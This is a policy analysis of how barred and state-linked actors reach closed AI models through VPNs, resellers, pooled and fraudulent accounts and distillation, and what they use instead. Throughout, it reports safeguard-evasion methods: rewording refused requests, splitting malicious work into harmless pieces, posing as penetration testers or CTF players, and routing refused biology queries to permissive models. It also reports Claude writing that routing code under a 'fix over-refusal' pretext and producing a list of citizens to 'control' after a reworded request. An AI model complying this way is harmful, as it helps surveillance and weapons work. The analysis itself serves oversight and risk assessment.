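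| Platform for virologists, some at military institutions; country withheld | Yes | Anthropic | Grant writing and building the platform | Not stated | Filters blocked the initial virus requests; Claude later edited research documents | Within days |
| User linked to law enforcement, China | Yes | OpenAI | Planning a covert campaign; editing status reports | Not stated | Editing help; the model refused to plan the campaign | Not stated |
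| Likely contractor for provincial governments, China | Yes | OpenAI | Posts about US data centres; harassment of dissidents | Not stated | Posts that drew little or no engagement | Not stated |
| UNC2970, North Korea | Yes | Google | Researching defence companies and their staff | Not stated | Material for posing as a recruiter | Not stated |

Nine of the ten actors came from countries that the provider did not serve. Regional blocks therefore failed to keep out groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the most obvious targets of those blocks. The proportion cannot be generalized to all state-linked users, because the companies chose which cases to publish.

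The exception is an operator whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to Emirati officials. Anthropic serves the United Arab Emirates, so its country restrictions did not bar this operator. An estimate of marginal risk that treats every state-linked operator as barred from closed models will therefore be wrong about those linked to governments on good terms with the United States.

Anthropic does not serve Mali, but OpenAI and Google do, so the consultant in Bamako could have opened an account with either without disguising his location. Either company might still have banned him under its rules on surveillance.

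### Every banned user had access first

Takedowns are often good news because they deprive an operation of a tool. A takedown is evidence that the actor lost some or all of its access to the model, but also that it had access until then.

Analysts looking for signs that attackers cannot use closed models may overlook that banned attackers had access before the ban. Before Anthropic banned the Iranian propaganda offices, they had used Claude to create campaign plans, operating manuals and databases of targets, work that Anthropic thought would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Claude therefore belongs in their baseline for those months, when a new open-weight model would have been an alternative to a model they were already using.

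Users got past the regional blocks with little effort. Most of the methods in the reports rely on ordinary consumer services such as VPNs, rented servers and foreign phone numbers. The weapons cell in Yemen used Claude Code even though Anthropic's country list is the strictest of the three. The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

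Marginal risk depends heavily on how long attackers keep access before a ban, which companies seldom report. The available figures suggest weeks or months. The Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets lasted nine months. A researcher working on bird flu in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The Russian drone team opened its nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began its weapons work in mid-May 2026. The accounts therefore stayed open for at least several months, although eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. But Anthropic's August 2025 report says the company stopped a North Korean malware group before the group could send any prompts.

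State-linked users also often had only partial access. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company estimated that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but did better after breaking the work into harmless-looking pieces. After Claude refused a Chinese police user's request, the user reworded it and received a document naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

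In its September report, Anthropic also says it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. That is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, and the export-control order in June left attackers at most about nine weeks with Fable 5 during the period the report covers. Investigations take time, so any misuse from those weeks may not have been found yet.

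### What happens after a ban

The virology platform is the only case in the table that the provider followed for any length of time after the ban, and the outcome was poor. The platform's developers sent traffic through American servers to get around the regional block and used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider keeps no copy of what users send. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments.

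The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's zero-data-retention partners. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

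Anthropic had a similar experience with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company it accuses of the largest distillation campaign it has measured. Alibaba is not state-linked in the sense used here, but Anthropic's rules bar it. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026.

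Both actors had money, technical staff and a strong reason to return, so they may not be typical. For most of the others, nobody outside the company knows what happened. Anthropic often says that it has added monitoring to catch new accounts, and it said it expected the people behind a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, who had already rotated through 29 accounts, to try again. When a report does not mention a return, the actor may have given up, moved to another model or come back unnoticed.

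An actor can keep some of what it gained from a closed model even after a permanent ban. Mali's surveillance system runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model, so Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude to improve it but could not shut it down. The Yemeni cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. Analysts estimating what a new open-weight release would add for either actor should include these tools in the baseline, even if they assume neither will open another account.

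### The users nobody catches

Nearly all the state-linked users in these reports had access, but the reports don't show that nearly all state-linked users do. The finding is true almost by definition, because an actor who fails to open an account rarely becomes a case study. The North Korean group that Anthropic stopped in 2025 is an exception.

The number of published cases is the product of four quantities:

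published cases = actors who try × share who get in × share the company catches × share it publishes

Readers can't tell from a company's threat reports how well it blocks barred groups, because they see only the cases it catches and publishes. Suppose that 100 barred groups try to use a model. If the company blocks 90, catches five of the 10 that get in and publishes every case, five cases appear in its reports. If it blocks only 10, catches 10 of the 90 that get in and publishes half of those cases, five still appear. A growing number of published cases doesn't prove that misuse is growing either, since the company may have hired more investigators.

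The companies do not publish overall figures for the misuse they detect. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's September report, but notes that it gives no such figures. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

The same report's section on biology comes closest to a systematic count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both beneficial and harmful uses. This is better evidence than a set of hand-picked cases because it covers a fixed period and includes harmless work. It suggests that such institutions use Claude fairly routinely. But the count leaves out anyone the search missed and anyone who tried to get access and failed.

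Careless users are also more likely to get caught. Google says in its February edition that it disrupted campaigns based on the attackers' "operational security failures". The Iranian propagandists named their employers in the chat. A more disciplined group would keep such details out of its prompts and might use keys stolen from a legitimate customer, so that its activity appears under that customer's name. A zero-data-retention service would also hide the content. The reports therefore probably under-represent the most careful state groups, which are among those that could do the most harm.

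The reports are biased in the other direction on how much users gain, because companies prefer to publish striking cases. The average state-linked user probably gains less from a closed model than the operators in the table did.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

The companies also have reasons to care how these reports look. The radio station WDBO noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning a stock market listing, two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post on the November findings, also promotes Google's own security product. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) repeated the post's title in a headline. OpenAI, which depends on data centres, presents opposition to them as a theme of Chinese propaganda in its June report. One campaign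 in that report was also connected to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. To its credit, OpenAI says that public concern about energy prices already existed and that it found no evidence of the campaign spreading beyond the campaign's own accounts.

A company may want to exaggerate how thoroughly it dealt with the problem, or how much its model helped, since that advertises the model. It has much less reason to invent a barred user getting in. Anthropic admitted that an operator returned within days and that its safeguards worked unevenly against the Chinese police. These admissions make it look worse, so they deserve more weight than its general assurances that it disrupted each operation.

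Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to the Russian espionage group, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation. But these checks concern the operations themselves, and only the provider has records of who used its model.

Claims about harm are weaker, because the provider often cannot see what an operation does with text or code once it leaves the service. OpenAI says it could not verify its figures for two scam networks, which came mainly from what the scammers typed.

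Another difficulty in using the reports to estimate marginal risk is that Anthropic measures "uplift", meaning how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation compared with doing the same work without AI. Someone deciding whether to release an open-weight model needs to know how much better off the attacker was with Claude than with the best model it could have downloaded. That difference may be small. The Chinese police appear to have gone ahead with their campaign against Japan's prime minister after ChatGPT refused to help, and a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences was also running a self-hosted model alongside it.

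However, these users went to some trouble to reach American models when they could have used Chinese ones openly. They may have found the American models better or more convenient. OpenAI could not say why the two Chinese operations it banned in June had chosen ChatGPT.

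## How much closed-model access do barred actors still get?

The cases in the threat reports are a tiny part of the unauthorised use of American models. Large Chinese companies have given their staff access through foreign offices, resellers in Beijing sell access to anyone who can pay in yuan, and AI laboratories have collected more than a hundred million answers through networks of fake accounts. Few of these users are attackers, but attackers can use the same routes, and the scale of this use is better evidence of how well the barriers hold than a few hand-picked cases.

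### Companies with offices abroad

In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that two of China's largest technology companies had got round Anthropic's rules. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), the financial company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they reached through VPNs. Some companies also had foreign subsidiaries get Claude through cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure.

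Anthropic's terms forbid all of this, but the practices reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law, so the companies risked little more than losing the accounts. A well-known company is presumably more likely than a hacking group to respect a supplier's terms, so if Ant and ByteDance were willing to break them, the ownership rule probably does little to deter a state agency that already runs front companies abroad.

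Anthropic has responded by looking harder for signs of users' real locations. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also describes a push to close these indirect channels. Neither account gives the number of users who lost access as a result.

### Buying from a reseller

People without a foreign employer can buy access from a reseller. The reseller holds accounts that appear to be in a permitted country, forwards its customers' requests to the model and sends back the answers. Customers don't need a VPN or a foreign bank card. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the buyers, along with businesses that build the model into their own products.

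Resellers in China sell access to Claude fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district, who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold such access. Chinese rules require AI services to register, so most resellers operate illegally in China too, but Qian writes that small ones usually escape punishment. The market seems to have survived the identity checks that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, since in October IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) covered a new report of rapid growth.

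Resold access can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Qian reports that resellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. Some resellers keep prices low by exploiting free credits and discounts, or by dividing one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Some accounts come from stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Resellers can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than they advertise, and earn more by selling records of customers' conversations.

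At these prices, a developer in Shanghai pays less for Claude than one in London, so the regional block has not made the model expensive for the people it excludes. However, they may not be getting the same product.

### What the buyer receives

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security tested whether resellers deliver what they sell. They searched the published code behind papers from two AI conferences for resellers' web addresses, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They identified 17 resellers, which 187 academic papers had used. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the resellers.

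The team tested three popular resellers in detail between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each (three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek), for a total of 24 combinations of reseller and model. They put the same exam questions to the resellers and to the official services and compared the scores. They also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to a set of probing questions with those of known models.

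Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the fingerprint test because their answers looked more like another model's. Three more matched the right model only loosely.

A failure did not always mean that the buyer got a worse model. In four of the eleven failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5-mini. Another four involved DeepSeek's models, which people in China can use without a reseller. In the other three, a small open-weight model seemed to have replaced an American closed one.

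Even those three are uncertain. Two were sold as GPT-5, but their fingerprints matched a nine-billion-parameter model. They scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam, and a model that small would be expected to score much lower. Fingerprinting was right 96% of the time on models that Zhang and colleagues had set up themselves, and they accept that a match does not prove which model a service uses.

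Performance dropped most for a model that passed the fingerprint test. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The drop was almost the same at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were supplying the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money, but could not confirm this.

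Qian's article presents the medical result as part of an audit of 17 resellers, but the result covers only one model at three of them. Other tests showed much smaller losses in accuracy. On mathematics and science questions, the most faithful of the three resellers averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official services. Price had no measurable relation to the loss in accuracy. Some of the audited services were not cheap, and one charged about seven times the official rate for an older Gemini model.

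A later and larger survey, BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), found far less substitution, with signs of it at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. BazaarLink has a commercial stake in this market and averaged fewer than four test runs per endpoint, so its low figure deserves less weight than the CISPA audit. But the CISPA team picked three resellers by popularity, so its 45.83% figure can't be generalized to the whole market either.

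A buyer in this market probably gets a useful model most of the time but cannot count on it for any particular task. This is tolerable for someone translating emails, but a bigger problem for someone relying on answers they cannot check, such as a novice asking about laboratory work.

### State groups and pooled accounts

State-linked groups have looked for the same kind of access. In its May 2026 report, Google described two such Chinese groups. UNC6201 tried to use software that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that lets many users share pooled accounts for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

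Pooling weakens takedowns because a group with accounts at three companies keeps working when one of them bans it. Losing a single account may delay it by only a few minutes. Both groups used software freely available online, so this kind of access doesn't require a state's resources.

Google does not say how many accounts either group obtained or how long the accounts lasted, and it describes UNC6201's effort only as an attempt. The finding is good evidence that state groups want closed models badly enough to organise a supply of accounts, but weaker evidence of how much use they got from the models.

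### Mass extraction

The largest known users of unauthorised access are companies that train their own models on a closed model's answers. They need answers in bulk, so their campaigns give some idea of how much access a well-funded barred organisation can obtain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so the regional block barring the company delayed its access to the newest model by a day at most.

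Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April 23 memo to the heads of federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lawfare quotes the memo as saying that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". That claim may partly reflect reports of such attacks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all made in February.

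Reported volumes have since grown much larger. Lawfare notes that Google's example in February was an attack of 100,000 queries. By September, Google was describing regular campaigns against its models, some with more than 100 million prompts, according to SecurityBrief US. The February figure covers a single attack, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

| Reported by | Company accused | Period | Volume | Fraudulent accounts |
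|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Not stated | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in one network |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Not stated |
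| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | More than 1,500 |
| Google, September 2026, according to SecurityBrief US | Not named | Not stated | Over 100 million prompts in some campaigns | Not stated |

Anthropic has a reason to publicise the campaigns, because it competes with these companies and argues for strict export controls on chips. But the figures also expose gaps in its own defences.

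Qian argues that the laboratories are customers of a much larger market that mostly serves ordinary developers, and that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the networks as something a few laboratories built for extraction. Anthropic's description partly supports her, because the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. Its September report also found that accounts supplying Alibaba had carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Adding up the account counts as if each belonged to one company would therefore be misleading. Shared networks also weaken access controls more than dedicated ones would, since a small buyer can use the infrastructure that large buyers pay for.

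Extraction on this scale does not show that a barred attacker gets help with harmful work. Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which a provider has no reason to refuse. But Anthropic reports that when Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, it found that the safeguards spoiled the results and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic saw no extraction attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

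### Access without knowing it

Anthropic says some barred users got Claude's help without knowing it, because Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One user, whom Anthropic assessed as likely affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. An IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency thought he was using DeepSeek.

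This complicates any estimate based on which models attackers appear to use. An analyst who sees a military user working with a Chinese company's online service might conclude that Chinese models are good enough for the job, without realizing that an American model did some of the work. This problem does not arise when the user runs downloaded weights on his own computer.

### The parts of effective access

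Blocks, bans and refusals limit a barred actor's effective access, but other factors can too. A reseller may deliver a worse model than it advertised, and an actor may choose not to use the model for some tasks because of its price or the need for secrecy.

Two groups with the same accounts can get very different amounts of help from a closed model. As an invented example, suppose an intelligence unit has 100 tasks for which a closed model would be useful. It considers 30 too secret to send to anyone else's computers. The model refuses 20 of the remaining 70, and the unit loses another 10 to bans or poor service. It gets usable help with 40 tasks, so its effective access is 40%, even though it has never had trouble opening an account. A fraud gang might withhold nothing and have few requests refused, which would put its effective access closer to 90%.

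The entries in the next table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Part | Intelligence service | Criminal group | Ordinary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Usually possible, given money, staff and companies abroad | Usually possible, through resellers or stolen credentials | Easy through a reseller |
| Price | Hardly matters | Matters for high-volume work, unless the accounts are stolen | Often the main reason for choosing a reseller |
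| Model delivered | Matters for technical work, but the service can run its own accounts | Matters more for malware than for scam messages | Matters, and is hard to check |
| Refusals | The main limit on work with weapons and software exploits | A limit on malware, much less on fraud | Seldom matters |
| Interruption by bans | Manageable with spare accounts | Costly during an attack, otherwise a nuisance | A nuisance |
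| Exposure of prompts | A serious risk, since prompts can reveal targets and methods | Some risk of arrest or blackmail | A risk to private data and an employer's code |

Resold models seem to keep their refusals, so an attacker whom the official model refuses has little to gain from buying the same model elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised in several ways, to both official and resold models and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Under the most effective disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google on one set of requests and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers, though some of that drop may come from worse answers rather than firmer refusals. Under another disguise, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official version.

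Bans probably interrupt a reseller's customers less than people with their own accounts. The reseller can move a customer's requests to another account, and Qian writes that suppliers can replace a banned proxy within hours. But resellers themselves are not always dependable, and four of the 17 in the CISPA study had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. Stolen keys can also stay usable for some time. In one case in Anthropic's September report, extortionists used a stolen key from a victim's software supplier for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

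Barred actors who use a reseller expose their prompts to both the reseller and the model provider. The reseller can keep every question and answer that passes through it. When Qian wrote, nobody had verified whether resellers were systematically selling these records. Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from outside vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own resale service, apparently to collect conversations for training. The two forwarded users described above showed the provider, an American company, footage from cameras outside military sites and working passwords for a Russian government database.

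This may be an intelligence service's strongest reason to prefer a model it can run itself, even a somewhat weaker one. A developer who wants help with a website has much less to hide. Criminal groups fall somewhere between, and many seem not to care. The extortion gangs in Anthropic's report did not hide their passwords and server addresses while they worked.

### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number is the share of closed-model traffic that is unauthorised. Anthropic did not publish the total number of exchanges with Claude during the months of Alibaba's campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate what percentage of them came from the campaign. They cannot work out the unauthorised share from country statistics either. Qian points out that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and implies that people in China account for some of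 it. But Singapore is also a rich city with many software companies, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate local use from use by people in China.

It is equally unclear how many unauthorised users intend harm. Most of the resellers' customers seem to want a better coding assistant. But Anthropic found one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Estimating how common sensitive work is would require a sample of many such accounts, and no provider has published one.

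There is even less evidence on identity checks. Anthropic says that signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and that it bans accounts that fail. It does not say how many accounts failed or how many of the people behind them regained access. The campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot ran from May to July 2026, after the checks had begun, and used thousands of accounts. Anthropic may never have requested documents for most of those accounts, or their suppliers may have been able to replace them faster than the checks removed them.

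Qian describes a trade in forged documents and in real people whom agents recruit in poorer countries to pass checks for someone else. Her main precedent comes from cryptocurrency, where black-market iris scans for the Worldcoin project sold for under $30. She also acknowledges using Claude from mainland China, by way of Singapore, without ever facing a check. This is one person's experience, but a state has at least as many options.

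Even complete figures on failed checks would not show how much access determined states still get. In the records, a spy who gives up when asked for a passport looks the same as a student who loses interest, and a spy who passes looks like an ordinary customer. Providers could learn more by hiring testers to try to get past the checks from barred countries, and could publish how many succeed. Testers would have less money and fewer false identities than an intelligence service, so their success rate would probably understate a state's.

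## What do barred actors use instead?

An intelligence service that does not want an American company or a Beijing reseller reading its prompts can download an existing open-weight model, use a closed model made in its own country, build its own model, or do the work without AI. The baseline for measuring marginal risk from that service should include all four options.

These options overlap. Military researchers who retrain a downloaded model then have their own model, but they still depended on someone else to release the original. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and keeps others closed, so a Chinese unit can get both open and closed models from one company.

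One alternative to closed models is to work without AI, which analysts can easily overlook. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology describes a Chinese contractor group that operated from May 2018 until June 2026. The group built QScan, a large-scale network-scanning platform, and its parent company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the military. Lee points out that human engineers had industrialised this work years before anyone thought of giving it to an AI agent. Using an AI model to scan networks may save such a group some labour, but the model replaces software that already worked.

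### Recorded use of open-weight models

The best-documented case involves APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. In June 2025 Google found the group using new malware against Ukraine, a program Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. While posing as an image generator, the program prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, to generate Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy the victim's documents into one folder. It ran the commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Google had never seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

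APT28's malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could have cut it off by revoking those tokens, much as a closed provider suspends an account. But because Qwen is open-weight, APT28 could then have rented it from another host or put a copy on its own server. The group probably gained little from the model, though, because copying documents into a folder takes a few standard commands, which malware authors have traditionally written into the program themselves.

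Research linked to China's military has moved from an American open-weight model to Chinese ones. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the weights back. By October 2025 Reuters was reporting that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek. These reports are good evidence of interest in open-weight models, but they only weakly suggest that the resulting tools work in the field.

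Chinese police also seem to run open-weight models on their own machines. The law-enforcement user in OpenAI's February 2026 report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user described AI as a tool for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, alongside some 300 human operators in that province alone. The output was not very effective. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of one unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments.

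The broadest claim comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which says Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, syndicated story, August 2026). TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from some of these operations. One group, Grimfengxi, had used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another, Teleboyi, to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's domains.

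TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the story does not state whether the hackers ran DeepSeek themselves or used the company's online service. The doubling is also hard to interpret, because the groups may have been expanding anyway and a task like collecting IP addresses needs no language model.

An attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026 used open-source software, but it may not have used an open-weight model. Lee reports that the Israeli firm Dream traced the attack to a tool built from two open-source agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan steps and operate other software. These frameworks can work with either open or closed models, and Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers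 had to get round the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised penetration test, a pretext that has also worked on Claude.

In another case from 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who had connected DeepSeek to an open-source framework called Hermes Agent and controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram. The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own online service. Investigators could see almost the whole operation because the agent, in response to a command, had started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the keys, target lists and session logs to anyone who looked. Unit 42 mentions no link to a state.

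| User | Model | Where it ran | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers linked to China's military (reported 2024) | Llama, adapted | Their own copy of the weights | Nobody |
| APT28, Russia (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face, probably on stolen tokens | Hugging Face |
| Police teams, China (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, according to one user | Locally, according to the same user | Nobody |
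| Grimfengxi and Teleboyi, China (reported 2026) | DeepSeek | Not stated | Depends on where it ran |
| Lone hacker in Zhuhai, no known state link (2026) | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek |
| Attackers of Taiwan's government (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In two of these cases, the attacker used the model through a company that could have refused or banned them. Counting every use of DeepSeek or Qwen as beyond anyone's control therefore overstates how much control has been lost. But a host's control only matters if the host is willing to use it. Lee complains that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their models, which makes operations that rely on them harder to trace and stop. DeepSeek may ban users without reporting it, but outsiders cannot estimate how often.

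### Do bans make attackers switch?

To show that barred actors use open-weight models because closed providers keep them out, an investigator would have to follow one group from before a ban to after it. The investigator would need to know which tasks the group did with the closed model, when it lost access, and what it used for the same tasks afterwards. Comparing the group with similar groups that kept their accounts would also help, since hackers may be taking up DeepSeek simply because it is cheap and good enough.

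The Zhuhai case has most of these elements. Besides DeepSeek, the hacker had set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both through a proxy service. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards refused requests that broke its rules, and that after further attempts it disabled an account it believes was part of the campaign. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

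That is plausible, but Unit 42 does not say when the ban happened or whether the hacker was already using DeepSeek by then. There are signs that the hacker preferred DeepSeek before the ban. The hacker maintained a public news feed of software flaws that used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, as if comparing models. The hacker hardly tried Claude Code, whose history held ten entries, nearly all connection checks.

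In mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese police user plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. By the end of the month the user had returned with a status report on the campaign, which was by then running. OpenAI found cartoons carrying the campaign's hashtag on the art site Pixiv. Four of the five on one account were labelled as AI-generated, apparently with another company's model.

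But this was a refusal, not a ban, and the user went on using ChatGPT for editing. It is also unclear what replaced ChatGPT in the planning. It may have been DeepSeek or a few officers in a meeting. The plan that ChatGPT refused to work on already had six parts, and the campaign broadly followed it, so the user may not have needed much help.

The virology platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 provides the best evidence on when barred actors switch to other models, because Anthropic kept monitoring after the ban. The platform's operator mostly went back to Claude and used other models only for the biology questions that Claude would have refused. This suggests that barred actors choose a model task by task.

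Many attackers respond to a refusal by changing their story. When Gemini refused requests from TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group that was developing its own malware, the group posed as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. A Chinese group told Gemini that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems, and got help it had previously been refused. Google describes both groups as learning to phrase requests better and doesn't mention either group moving to another model. Setting up a new model takes longer than writing a new pretext, and the model may be worse.

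Other attackers use somebody else's account after their own is banned. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties for a month, relying entirely on stolen API keys for model access. The activist used a tool that rotated between the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Banning one of these keys would have hurt a legitimate customer and barely slowed the attacker.

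These examples probably make switching look rarer than it is, because a provider can see a user who comes back but loses track of one who leaves for a downloaded model. TeamT5, which tracks attackers, has a different impression. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to get round, which is why Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek. Li was comparing safeguards, so his account supports the idea that refusals push hackers towards open-weight models, but he did not say that bans do.

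TeamT5's own cases include an exception. A group called Slime22 told Claude Code that an engineer was running a security test, then used it to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network.

### Why China is a poor example

China supplies most of the cases above, but Chinese hacking units are unusual among barred actors because Chinese companies make some of the world's best open-weight models. If an American developer releases a new open-weight model, a Chinese unit gains only what that model does better than DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, which the unit already has.

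A Chinese developer's release may help the Chinese state even less, since the state could probably use its legal powers over companies to obtain the model anyway. The extra help goes to foreign actors, such as the Russian hacking group APT28, which benefited from Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Lawfare predicted that a capable domestic model would make hacking easier for Chinese spies but would not transform it, since more than 20 China-backed groups were already using Gemini. TeamT5's figures suggest that the effect on the number of attacks may have been larger than Lawfare predicted. The prediction has held up fairly well for the type of attack, because most of what TeamT5 describes is familiar work done faster.

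However, China's supply of models depends partly on American ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI state that copying the abilities of American models is the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times. If the agencies are right, better defences against mass extraction would slow the improvement of Chinese models, both for Chinese units and for everyone abroad who downloads them. Models already published would remain available. The counts of exchanges that Anthropic has published measure how much the companies extracted, but not how much the extraction improved their models.

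### Russia, Iran, North Korea and sanctioned groups

Russia has its own developers, including Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber, but the recorded cases point to foreign models. APT28 used a Chinese model, the operator who handled data from a Russian defence agency thought he was using DeepSeek, and the espionage group that resembles Midnight Blizzard built its operation on Claude. A Russian unit that lost its Claude accounts could switch to Chinese open-weight models, so foreign releases probably matter more to it than to a Chinese unit.

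Public reports of AI use by Iranian actors are almost entirely about American closed models. Iranian propaganda and surveillance units used Claude, and TEMP.Zagros used Gemini. This may reflect who publishes threat reports more than what Iranians use, since neither Anthropic nor Google would see a copy of Qwen running on a server in Tehran. Anyone in Iran can download the same weights APT28 could, but running the largest models takes expensive chips that export controls make harder to buy.

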